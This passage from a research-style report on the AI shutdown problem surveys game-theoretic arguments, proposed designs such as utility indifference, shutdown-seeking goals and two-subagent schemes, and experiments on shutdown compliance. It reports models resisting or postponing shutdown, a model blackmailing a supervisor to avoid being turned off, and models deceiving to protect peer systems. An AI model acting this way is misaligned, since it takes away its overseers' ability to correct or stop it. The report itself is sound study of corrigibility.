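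Smaller models can fail to take the last round into account. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model nearly always contributed its usual amount in a round that the prompt identified as the last. By contrast, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that defected in the third of three rounds because there were "no future rounds to consider".

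A model also needs information about when a game will end for the ending to affect its choices. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through all 15 rounds of a game. The first version compared these rates with the prediction from backward induction, but a correction withdrew the comparison because the prompts had never stated when the game would end. None of these experiments shut the model down when the game ended, so they provide direct evidence about last rounds but only indirect evidence about shutdown.

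### Whether to announce the time

If a known date makes cooperation unravel, designers might prefer to keep the date of shutdown secret. Game theory gives this some support. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.) Announcing a range, such as "some time between four and six", may not be enough, since the agent can still reason backwards from the latest time.

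But keeping the shutdown date secret doesn't fix the underlying problem. An agent that behaves well only because of future rewards will stop behaving well once it works out the date, which it may well do if it has access to calendars and maintenance tickets. It would also have learned that its operators hide things from it. Being vague about the date does little to prevent resistance either, because an agent with a lot to lose may resist even if it thinks shutdown is unlikely.

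Keeping the shutdown time secret also prevents the agent from preparing, so announcing it is usually the better policy when the agent has work to hand over. Operators can keep the notice short and withdraw permission for large or irreversible changes before shutdown. They could also make the time truly random, but that raises other problems.

### Good conduct at the end

If operators give a database agent ten minutes' notice of shutdown, it should not start a change that takes twenty. It should finish or reverse its current step so that no record is left half-altered, write down what work remains, give back its passwords and computing resources, and stop on time. It should not launch other programs to continue its work without permission. Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement would allow it to build only machines that also obey shutdown commands.

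An order to stop immediately leaves no time for tidying up. Biyani and colleagues describe a case in which the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". But the operators may be stopping the agent precisely because they think the fix is harmful, in which case they would not want it submitted. If they want a handover, they can ask for one in the order. In the tests that Biyani and colleagues built from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, 14.4% of non-compliant responses gave being nearly finished as the reason.

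Getting an agent to want a good handover is harder than describing one. Suppose that writing notes takes a timestep in which the agent could produce 4 units of work, but would save its successor 20 units. An agent that counts only its own output doesn't write the notes. An agent that also counts its successor's output does, but this motive also gives it a reason to avoid shutdown if it believes it would do the job better than its successor. The motive is harmless while shutdown is unavoidable, but the agent may try to prevent shutdown if it comes to think it can.

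### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the more radical solution of making shutdown the agent's only final goal. To get useful work out of the agent, the operators put barriers between it and its shutdown button and remove them once it has completed its tasks. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. If the agent learns to break such codes, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. The goal therefore acts as a tripwire that disables the agent when it acquires a dangerous skill.

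Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal also avoids a problem that regularity creates. An agent that wants to make at least 1,000 paperclips, and gives every possibility a positive credence, never becomes certain that it has made them, so it always has some reason to recount them or make more. The resources it uses up in doing so could eventually bring it into conflict with people. An agent that aims to shut down avoids this problem because it can't keep checking whether it succeeded once it has shut down.

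Soares and colleagues raised the main objection, that such an agent may manipulate or threaten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down. For example, designers could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the agent's computing power until it can do nothing to speed up the process. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may be impossible to design an environment that discourages misbehaviour by a superintelligent agent, and that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal.

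In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a version in which the agent's primary goal is shutdown, and it pursues a useful secondary goal if it fails to shut itself down. The agent works inside a deliberately weak barrier, with a shutdown button just outside and a much stronger barrier beyond that. Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. An agent previously trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world in the meantime. People might come to depend on an agent that later reaches the button and shuts down. They might also respond to each shutdown by restarting the agent behind a stronger barrier, which would defeat the purpose.

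Training could also produce the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown in their own right, and so stays on to keep taking them. Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown would be comparatively easy to teach by reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards. But *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) does not include this approach among the few proposals for the shutdown problem that researchers have tested experimentally.

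Giving an agent the goal of being shut down works only if shutdown depends on what the agent does. If a shutdown-seeking agent is certain that its operators will turn it off at 5 p.m. regardless, completing its tasks no longer brings it closer to its goal, so it has no reason to work or behave well. If it prefers an earlier shutdown, it has a reason to look for ways to force one. Conitzer's secondary goal would help only if the agent also used it to choose between acts equally certain to lead to shutdown. Shutdown-seeking therefore seems better suited to testing agents during development, where operators can keep shutdown conditional and restart after a failure, than to agents with a fixed retirement date.

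### Telling language models that shutdown is coming

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment on current models. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction made clear that models should comply even if this interrupted their task, and fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

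*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the models also resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again, and describes this as survival behaviour. The researchers were more cautious. According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, they guessed that such dramatic wording leads models to infer that the situation is fictional, but they did not think this could explain all of the resistance.

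Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), traces the resistance to conflicting instructions. Using a similar set-up, they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately triggered the shutdown. The model complied 7% of the time with no advance instruction and 84% with a warning to comply. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to go ahead with it, compliance rose to 100%. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with the clarified instructions, and all three models complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

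The 7% figure overstates the problem because the strict measure counts a model as non-compliant if it tried to save its answers first. The clarification tests are good evidence that these models were mostly trying to finish their task. One commenter on the post objected that the theory predicts this, since an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. On that view, the results show that clear instructions can outweigh the motive to resist shutdown in this setting, but not that the motive is absent.

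In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, a Claude model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model tried to blackmail the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. Anthropic reported, in a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm in such scenarios, but that it knew of no such case in real use.

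Shutdown was avoidable in all of these experiments. The models in the maths experiments could put it off by not asking for the next problem, and the supervisor in the emails could cancel it. The experiments therefore reveal little about how a model would behave if it were certain that nothing could prevent its shutdown.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models in a more ordinary situation, a mid-task interruption. They ran 63,000 tests in which models could check a request's digital signature, and smaller sets in which they couldn't. They also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files or data that the models read while working. The right response to these requests is to ignore them. The rates below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

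| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

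When there is no signature check, much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who sent the request. But doubt doesn't explain all of it, because in tests built from real conversations with software developers, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model that manipulated its operators into never sending a request would score as fully compliant.

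The shutdown of other AI systems may also affect how an agent behaves. The OECD incident summary *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes research in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models used deception, without being instructed to, to keep other AI systems from being shut down. An agent with that tendency could misuse its remaining time even if it had accepted its own shutdown.

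### Why an announcement does not produce certainty

None of these experiments shows what a model does at a credence of 1, because a prompt that announces a shutdown doesn't make a model certain of it. As with the entry in the maintenance log, a model can be certain that the announcement is there and still doubt that it is true. If the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the announcement being part of a staged test with no real shutdown, its credence in shutdown can't be higher than 0.6.

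Such doubts do appear in models' responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received no advance warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned in 33% of cases that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but 89% of them included this suggestion. On Terminal-Bench 2, Biyani and colleagues found that 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious.

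Behaviour doesn't show whether a model is certain of shutdown either. A model that complies may believe that shutdown is certain, or it may think the announcement is fake and see no harm in playing along. A model that resists may be certain that it will shut down if it does nothing, but if it is resisting in order to survive, it must think resistance might work. A survival motive is also hard to establish. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which had a small model choose between staying on and stopping, cautions that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

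Researchers could learn more by offering a model a series of bets on its own shutdown at increasingly unfavorable odds. If it accepted them all, they could conclude that it acted as though its credence in shutdown was very high. But for any finite list of bets with finite stakes, some credence slightly below 1 would lead to the same choices, so researchers could never establish that its credence was exactly 1.

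## When the agent is certain, or acts as if certain, that shutdown will not come

An agent that is certain nobody will ever press its shutdown button has no motive to disable the button, but it also has no motive to keep it working, which is the main reason a designer might fear this kind of certainty.

Suppose a warehouse robot notices that the wire from its shutdown button has frayed. Replacing the wire takes a minute, in which the robot could move one more box. Even if its designers have made it care a great deal about stopping when told, the expected benefit of the repair is the value of stopping properly multiplied by the robot's credence that someone will tell it to stop. If that credence is 0, the repair has no expected benefit, so the robot moves the box. For the same reason, if it writes software to run a fleet of forklifts, it won't spend effort on making them obey the button. It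 also won't try to keep its loads where it could put them down safely at short notice. If it runs short of copper, it may pull out the wire and use it. The button therefore stops working even though the robot never tries to resist shutdown.

An agent can neglect its button in this way without having any false beliefs. The best-known example comes from a method called utility indifference.

### How utility indifference works

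Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analyzed a version of it. The method compensates the agent for being shut down, which removes its preference for keeping the shutdown button unpressed without changing its beliefs.

The designers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, *U*N, measures how well the agent does its job. The shutdown utility, *U*S, is high if the agent stops properly after a press and low if it doesn't. If the agent's first action, before it sees the button, is *a*, its overall utility is

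*U*N, if nobody presses the button

*U*S + *f*(*a*), if somebody does

where the correction *f*(*a*) is

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*N given no press] − E[*U*S given a press].

E is the expected value after action *a*. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected to achieve without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

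For example, suppose the agent's usual plan is worth 10 if nobody presses the button. After a press, the shutdown utility is 2 if the agent stops and 0 if it carries on. The correction is 10 − 2, or 8. After a press, stopping is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 8 = 8, so the agent stops. If the agent gave up 1 unit of utility to make a press less likely, its plan would be worth 9 without a press. The correction would fall to 7, so stopping after a press would also be worth 2 + 7 = 9. The agent prefers 10 to 9, so it doesn't try to prevent a press.

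A fixed compensatory reward would not work, because the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown, then wins the lottery and gains a reason to avoid it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that *utility indifference* can also fail if the compensatory reward is what the agent would expect after it had already reached a state in which people can shut it down, because the agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that state. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

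The reason the agent acts as if nobody will press the button follows from the definition of the correction:

E[*U* given no press] = E[*U*N given no press]

E[*U* given a press] = E[*U*S given a press] + *f*(*a*) = E[*U*N given no press].

The agent's expected utility is an average of these two numbers, weighted by the chances of no press and a press. Since the numbers are equal, the weights make no difference. Before it sees the button, the agent therefore ranks its actions only by how well they would turn out if nobody pressed the button. Even if it correctly believes that the chance of a press is 0.95, it makes the same choices as a normal-utility maximizer that puts the chance at 0.

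### What the agent neglects

The frayed wire is a problem for this agent too. Suppose the agent cannot stop properly with a broken wire, so its shutdown utility after a press is 0 instead of 2. The correction then rises from 8 to 10, and the agent still expects a total of 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Repairing the wire would use 0.1 units and lower both totals to 9.9, so the agent leaves it broken.

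Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however easy the repair is and however bad the failure to stop would be. In their example, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) note that an indifferent agent also need not make sure it receives the right instructions.

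The agent also plans badly for the time it has left. Suppose it will be shut down tomorrow with probability 0.95. It can do a small job today, worth 1, or spend today preparing a larger job that is worth 3 only if the agent survives.

| Action | Value if shut down | Value if it survives | Actual expected value | Value the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small job today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepare the larger job | 0 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |

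An ordinary maximizer does the small job, and would prepare the larger one only if its chance of survival were above one third. The as-if-certain agent prepares the larger job at any chance of survival above zero. Over 100 separate choices like this one, it would achieve about 15 units in total on average, compared with 100 from doing the small jobs. Thornley makes the same criticism of Armstrong's approach and proposes Neutrality+ as an alternative. Under Neutrality+, an agent ignores its influence on when it is shut down but can still take the likely timing into account.

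An indifferent agent may even cause its own shutdown. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 units of normal utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

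Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, because the agent would ask what would happen if the button stayed unpressed, without treating that as evidence about the coin. They think the agent's neglect of the button is harder to fix, because the correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses by being unable to stop.

### When a press has probability zero or one

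An indifferent agent acts as if a press had probability zero, but if it actually assigns a press probability zero, the term E[*U*S given a press] is undefined, and so is the correction. In the simple model used by Soares and colleagues, who don't discuss this case, the agent can still choose both of its actions. When it chooses the first, a press has no weight, so if the program leaves it out of the sum, the agent maximizes its normal utility. If someone then presses the button anyway, the agent chooses the final action with the highest *U*S + *f*(*a*). The correction is the same for every final action, so any number in its place would lead to the same choice, and the agent stops.

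That works only because the agent in the model knows exactly what each final action would achieve. A real agent might be unsure whether stopping a crane immediately would drop its load. It would then need probabilities for what happens after a press. A Popper function could supply these, but the ratio formula cannot.

Certainty that someone *will* press the button is more disruptive, because it leaves E[*U*N given no press] undefined. The agent uses that value to rank its first actions, so it has no way to choose between them. At a credence of 0.999999 in a press, the value is still defined and the agent chooses as usual.

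### Holtman's version

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into this problem while simulating an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 units before people press a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 units afterward. Each electric car always earns 1 unit. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth timestep, but the agent can give up one of the ten cars it builds in a timestep to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the press.

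The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, so just before the press it is certain that the press is coming. When Holtman tried the correction from Soares and colleagues, the simulator had to calculate what would happen given no press, which was undefined because that event had probability zero. Holtman "somewhat arbitrarily" replaced each undefined value with 0, and the agent went back to lobbying for a later press. Holtman points out that no other constant would have worked, since the compensation has to match what the agent would lose.

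Holtman next removed the conditions from the correction, so that it was no longer calculated by assuming a press or no press. With this version, the agent behaved well when lobbying had little effect, but lobbied for an earlier press when lobbying had more. This happened because the correction re-evaluated the agent's last action before the press. If that action had produced nine petrol cars, the correction counted them at 2 each and then subtracted them at −2 each, which gave the agent an unearned bonus of 36. The agent valued early rewards more than late ones, so it tried to collect the bonus sooner.

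The final design calculates the correction from the situation just after the press. It adds what an agent with the normal rewards would expect to earn from that point on, and subtracts what an agent with the post-press rewards would expect. Neither calculation is conditional on the button being unpressed, so neither divides by zero. With this correction, the agent did not lobby at any of the strengths shown. It also stopped treating the arm in the coin example as a way to win. It accepted a similar gamble only when the chance of winning was at least 0.5, whereas the agent with the original correction accepted at 0.3.

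This agent's calculations include an exact prediction of the button press, so Holtman warns that it is "not completely accurate" to describe the agent as believing that the button will never be pressed. But the prediction does not affect how the agent invests. In one simulation, it gave up a timestep's production just before the press to upgrade its petrol line, and never used the upgrade.

The agent also failed to preserve an ability it would need later. In another simulation, a physical process was going to disable its ability to build electric cars at timestep 10. The agent could have prevented this at timestep 3 by building one fewer car, but it didn't. After the button press, it built electric cars for three timesteps and then built nothing.

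To fix this, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 units that applies whenever an agent with the post-press rewards could no longer achieve a set minimum. The agent then gave up the one car. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. When the agent chose a second assembly line, the penalty also made it pick one that responded to stop signals over an equally expensive one that did not. Without the penalty, the agent had no preference.

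The penalty covers only what the post-press rewards measure. In Holtman's example, the agent has no reason to ensure that a machine that makes petrol engines can be stopped, because the post-press rewards count only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control over their machines anyway, since they may want to reassign them to new tasks, but the design does not guarantee this.

The penalty also doesn't protect the button itself, because it applies to what the agent could do after a press, not to whether a press would get through. When Holtman let the agent without the penalty disable its button, it left the button alone if disabling it would reduce that timestep's production by 1%, but was willing to disable it for a 1% increase. Holtman therefore recommends making the button hard to tamper with. In one suggested design, an operations centre regularly sends the agent signed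 permission to continue, and the agent treats silence as a press. This also makes neglect less dangerous, because a broken connection would stop the agent instead of leaving it running.

### Planting a real false belief

Designers could try to make an agent believe that shutdown is impossible, instead of adjusting its utilities. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists this "ignorance" among the proposed ways to stop agents from resisting. The paper credits the idea to earlier work and does not develop it, because it focuses on agents that are unsure what people want.

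A false belief that shutdown will not come leads to the same neglect and bad investments as utility indifference. It can also stop the agent from responding when the shutdown button is pressed. Like the agent that took every shutdown notice for a drill or a prank, an agent with this belief may blame a real press on a faulty sensor and keep working. An agent with utility indifference could have an accurate credence in a press all along, so it would recognize the press as real and switch to its shutdown utility.

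Even if designers could reliably plant the belief, Thornley's other two objections would remain. The agent might discover that the belief is false, or it might revise its true beliefs to fit the false one. Thornley imagines an agent that makes up new laws of physics because the ones it believes in imply that shutdown is possible.

How the agent learns determines which of these two problems occurs. An agent that strictly follows conditionalization will never discover that its belief is false, but it may adopt increasingly strange explanations for the evidence. An agent that learns less strictly may realize that the belief is false. If only that belief kept it from resisting shutdown, it would then have the usual reasons to resist.

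Leaving shutdown out of the agent's model altogether prevents the strange explanations, at least until the agent thinks of shutdown for itself. But an agent with no concept of shutdown has no reason to interpret a button press as an order to stop.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* tries to keep an agent prepared for both outcomes by building it from two subagents. One pursues the ordinary task and assumes that nobody will press the shutdown button. The other pursues a proper shutdown and assumes that someone will press it. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. Otherwise, it takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

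Each subagent is willing to give up all control in the case it assumes won't happen, because it expects to lose nothing by doing so. The subagents therefore agree that the shutdown subagent will take control if the button is pressed and the working subagent will have control if it isn't.

The subagents suppose that something outside the model sets the button, rather than conditioning on the button's state. This is called an intervention and is written do(button = pressed). To calculate its effects, the agent needs a causal model, which is a set of rules for how each thing depends on others. The agent replaces the rule for the button with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

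Intervening on the button, rather than conditioning on a press, avoids dividing by zero. Suppose an agent is certain that nobody will press its button, and has a credence of 0.1 that the wire is broken. The probability that it stops *given* a press is 0/0, which is undefined. But if its model includes the rule that a press stops it exactly when the wire is intact, the probability that it stops under do(button = pressed) is 0.9. If the subagents conditioned instead, the shutdown subagent's expected utility would be undefined whenever the agent was certain that the button would not be pressed. Intervening still requires a model that includes the button and the effects of pressing it, so it cannot help an agent whose model lacks them.

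Carey and Everitt use interventions in their definition of obedience for a similar reason. An agent is obedient if it would certainly shut down under an intervention that makes a person request shutdown. They also define a weaker property, obedience on distribution, which requires only that the probability that a person asks and the agent doesn't shut down is 0. If nobody will ever ask, every agent has the weaker property, including one that has deleted its shutdown code. A chatbot that always talked its user out of asking would also be obedient on distribution. Carey and Everitt rule out that chatbot with a separate requirement that the person asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

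Interventions also remove a motive to manipulate the button, as an exchange in the comments on the proposal shows. One commenter described three equally likely scenarios. Someone presses the button in the first and nobody does in the second, and both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, the working subagent gets 6 and the shutdown subagent gets −6.

If the subagents condition on the button's state, they both want the agent to leave the button unpressed in the third scenario. The working subagent then averages 0 and 6 and expects 3, while the shutdown subagent excludes the third scenario and expects 0. If the agent would press the button there, they expect 0 and −3 respectively. If the subagents use interventions instead, each averages over all three scenarios, because supposing a button state gives it no information about which scenario it is in. The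 working subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2, whatever the agent would do with the button, so they have no reason to agree on a plan for it.

The shutdown subagent also gives the agent a reason to prepare for the button being pressed. It would veto a new machine that ignored the button if the machine would make shutdown go worse than the default action would. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, so the agent should also repair a frayed wire between the button and itself. But neither has any reason to make sure people can reach the button, since both assume its state is already settled. Wentworth and Lorell say their agent would not particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect. One commenter suggested that the subagents might like the button to be in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no people nearby.

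According to Carey and Everitt, Jessica Taylor's "causal indifference", a related method that also uses interventions, has a similar limit. It gives an agent reasons to prepare for any instruction and to avoid building machines that would disobey one, but no reason to keep people properly informed. People need good information to know when to press the button.

The veto creates another problem. A commenter on the two-subagent proposal imagined an investment that loses 1 unit now and gains 10 in every later timestep. The shutdown subagent assumes the agent won't be running in those later timesteps, so it might veto the investment even if an early shutdown were very unlikely. One author replied that this depends on the shutdown subagent's utility function, which need not count the loss. That is true, but the designers then have to find a utility function that permits useful work but rules out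 dangerous work. If the function ranks doing nothing above everything else, the shutdown subagent will veto every action.

A commenter also disagreed with the post about whether Holtman had already solved the problem. One author, after about an hour with Holtman's paper, argued that the agent would build machines that resist shutdown because, until the button is pressed, it acts as though its normal rewards will apply forever. The commenter replied that the added penalty prevents this and that the simulations show the agent choosing the stoppable machine. The simulations support the commenter on the case Holtman tested, but the engine-making machine supports the author's broader complaint that Holtman's patches may not carry over to new cases.

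Interventions also have a drawback, because an agent that uses them ignores the evidence a press would provide. Suppose the operators rarely press the button unless they have found a serious fault. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.01 in such a fault might reasonably raise it to 0.9 after a press. Under do(button = pressed), the credence stays at 0.01, because the calculation treats the press as unrelated to the operators' reasons. As one commenter pointed out, an agent that bets on this basis will lose money to anyone who knows that people cause the presses.

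Ignoring the operators' reasons is useful while the agent is planning, because it removes the agent's motive to influence the operators. But after a real press, those reasons can affect what the agent should do, such as whether to submit finished work or leave it for someone to check. To take them into account, the agent needs credences conditional on a press. If it had assigned probability zero to a press, neither the ratio formula nor the intervention can provide those credences.

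## Popper functions: beliefs conditional on an event of probability zero

A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a value directly to the probability of A given B instead of calculating it from unconditional probabilities, so B can have probability zero. An agent that uses one can therefore have credences conditional on a press it considers impossible. Its ordinary credence in A is the probability of A given something that has to be true, such as "either it is raining or it isn't". No published work appears to apply Popper functions to the shutdown problem, so the shutdown examples that follow are this report's own applications of the general theory.

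### Why start from conditional probability

Popper's reason came from the philosophy of science. He held that a universal law, such as "all copper conducts electricity", has probability zero. Scientists still need to know how probable a piece of evidence would be if the law were true, but the ratio formula gives 0/0 for that probability.

Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi was addressing a different problem. Statisticians sometimes start with possibilities spread so widely that no probabilities adding up to 1 can describe them. For example, if every whole number is equally likely to be picked, 3 has no sensible overall probability, but it has a probability of 1/10 given that the number picked is between 1 and 10. Rényi's mature theory allows conditional probabilities without unconditional ones, but it rules out conditions with probability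 zero, so it doesn't help an agent that receives an order it thought impossible.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that all probability is conditional, because every judgement of probability depends on what a person knows at the time. In the theory Lester Dubins developed from de Finetti's work, an agent can condition on anything that isn't a contradiction.

Hájek gives the most prominent argument against defining conditional probability by the ratio formula. He argues that the formula fails to capture what people mean by conditional probability, because conditional probabilities often have obvious values where the formula gives none. People had the idea before they had the formula, and they use it in learning and in making decisions, so defining a symbol as the ratio doesn't settle whether the formula captures the idea.

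Suppose someone picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is 0. Yet given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. The formula can also fail when the condition has no assigned probability, not even 0. Someone who knows nothing about Joe may have no credence about whether he will toss a fair coin, but the probability of heads given that he tosses it fairly is still 1/2. Similarly, an agent that is still deciding whether to press its own shutdown button can have a credence in shutdown given that it presses, without having a credence about whether it will press.

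Hájek keeps the ratio formula as a constraint. When P(A and B) and P(B) both exist and P(B) is above zero, the probability of A given B must equal P(A and B)/P(B). Replacing the formula with a Popper function therefore changes nothing in ordinary cases.

Easwaran rejects one of Hájek's other examples, in which someone learns that a die landed odd and should still give "it landed even" a probability of 1 given that it landed even. Easwaran argues that once the person has ruled out an even number, probabilities conditional on an even number have no use. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did" makes sense only because we allow that we might be wrong about Oswald. Easwaran finds the equator example more convincing, because nothing has ruled out the equator.

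A mistaken certainty about a future shutdown falls between the die and equator examples. An agent may give a credence of 0 to running past noon, but it hasn't yet observed what happens at noon and will soon find out. It could therefore need credences conditional on being wrong.

### The axioms

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, gives a short set of axioms. All values lie between 0 and 1, and in slightly different notation the rules are:

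1. P(B given B) = 1. Anything is certain on the supposition that it is true.
2. P(A or B given C) = P(A given C) + P(B given C), if A and B cannot both be true.
3. P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given A and C).

The third is the multiplication rule. For example, the probability that someone presses the button and the agent's work survives is the probability of a press multiplied by the probability that the work survives given a press. If C is something that has to be true, the rule becomes

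P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The multiplication rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). When P(A) is above zero, dividing both sides by P(A) gives the ratio formula. When P(A) is zero, both sides are zero, so the rule allows any value for P(B given A).

Popper's original system has six axioms and applies to sentences instead of sets of possibilities. *Popper Functions* (Koons 2025) lists a modern version, which includes the multiplication rule, a requirement that at least one probability differs from 1, and rules that treat "A and B" the same as "B and A". It omits Popper's rule that A and B together are never more probable than A alone, and without that rule some values could be negative.

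Koons's list also contains an exception. P(A given B) and P(not-A given B) add up to 1 for every A unless everything has probability 1 given B, in which case philosophers call B abnormal. Contradictions are abnormal. For example, "The agent is running and the agent is not running" implies both that the agent is running and that it isn't, so each has probability 1 given the contradiction, and their probabilities add up to 2. Halpern's version avoids this by not allowing contradictions as conditions.

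Popper's system also allows a consistent possibility to be abnormal, which a designer should avoid. If an agent treats "someone presses the button" as abnormal, then given a press it is certain both that stopping is safe and that stopping is not safe. Every abnormal condition has probability zero, but the converse need not hold.

Abnormal conditions also limit how much a Popper function can help an agent that has accepted bad evidence. Easwaran shows that if an agent conditionalizes on A and later on not-A, it has in effect conditioned on a contradiction, so all its credences become 1. The agent that read the maintenance log conditionalized on "an engineer has disconnected the button". If it later conditionalized on "no engineer has disconnected the button", a Popper function would leave it certain of every proposition. Popper functions therefore work for a certainty that the agent started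 with or was given as a forecast, but not for one that it learned as evidence.

### A shutdown that does not happen

Suppose an agent must shut down at time 1, 2 or 3 and is certain that it will be time 1. Its designers also specify that, conditional on not shutting down at time 1, it should have a credence of 0.7 in time 2 and 0.3 in time 3. The ratio formula can't produce these credences, because it would have to divide by the probability of "not time 1", which is 0.

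| Given that shutdown comes at | Credence in time 1 | Credence in time 2 | Credence in time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Time 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Time 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first rule holds because, in every row, the credences in the times named by the condition add up to 1. The second holds if the agent's credence in a group of times, such as "time 2 or 3", is always the sum of its credences in each. For the multiplication rule, start from the top row and suppose first that shutdown comes at time 2 or 3, and then that it comes at time 2. The rule requires

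P(time 2) = P(time 2 or 3) × P(time 2 given time 2 or 3),

which is 0 = 0 × 0.7. Starting instead from the row for "time 2 or 3" gives 0.7 = 0.7 × 1. The other cases work in the same way.

After making the agent certain of time 1, the designers' only free choice was the figure of 0.7. The axioms determine the rest. With a longer list, such as 365 days and "later or never", the designers would choose one set of positive credences for the 365 entries that the agent considers impossible, and this would determine its credences given any combination of entries.

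The agent can now plan for the case in which it is wrong. Suppose that if it is still running after time 1, it can either write handover notes, which are worth 4 whenever it shuts down, or start a job that is worth 10 if it lasts until time 3 and nothing if it doesn't. Given that it does not shut down at time 1, the expected utilities are:

Notes: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4

Job: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

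The agent therefore plans to write the notes. It would plan to start the job if its credence in time 3, given not time 1, were above 0.4. Both plans have the same unconditional expected utility because they differ only in a case with probability 0.

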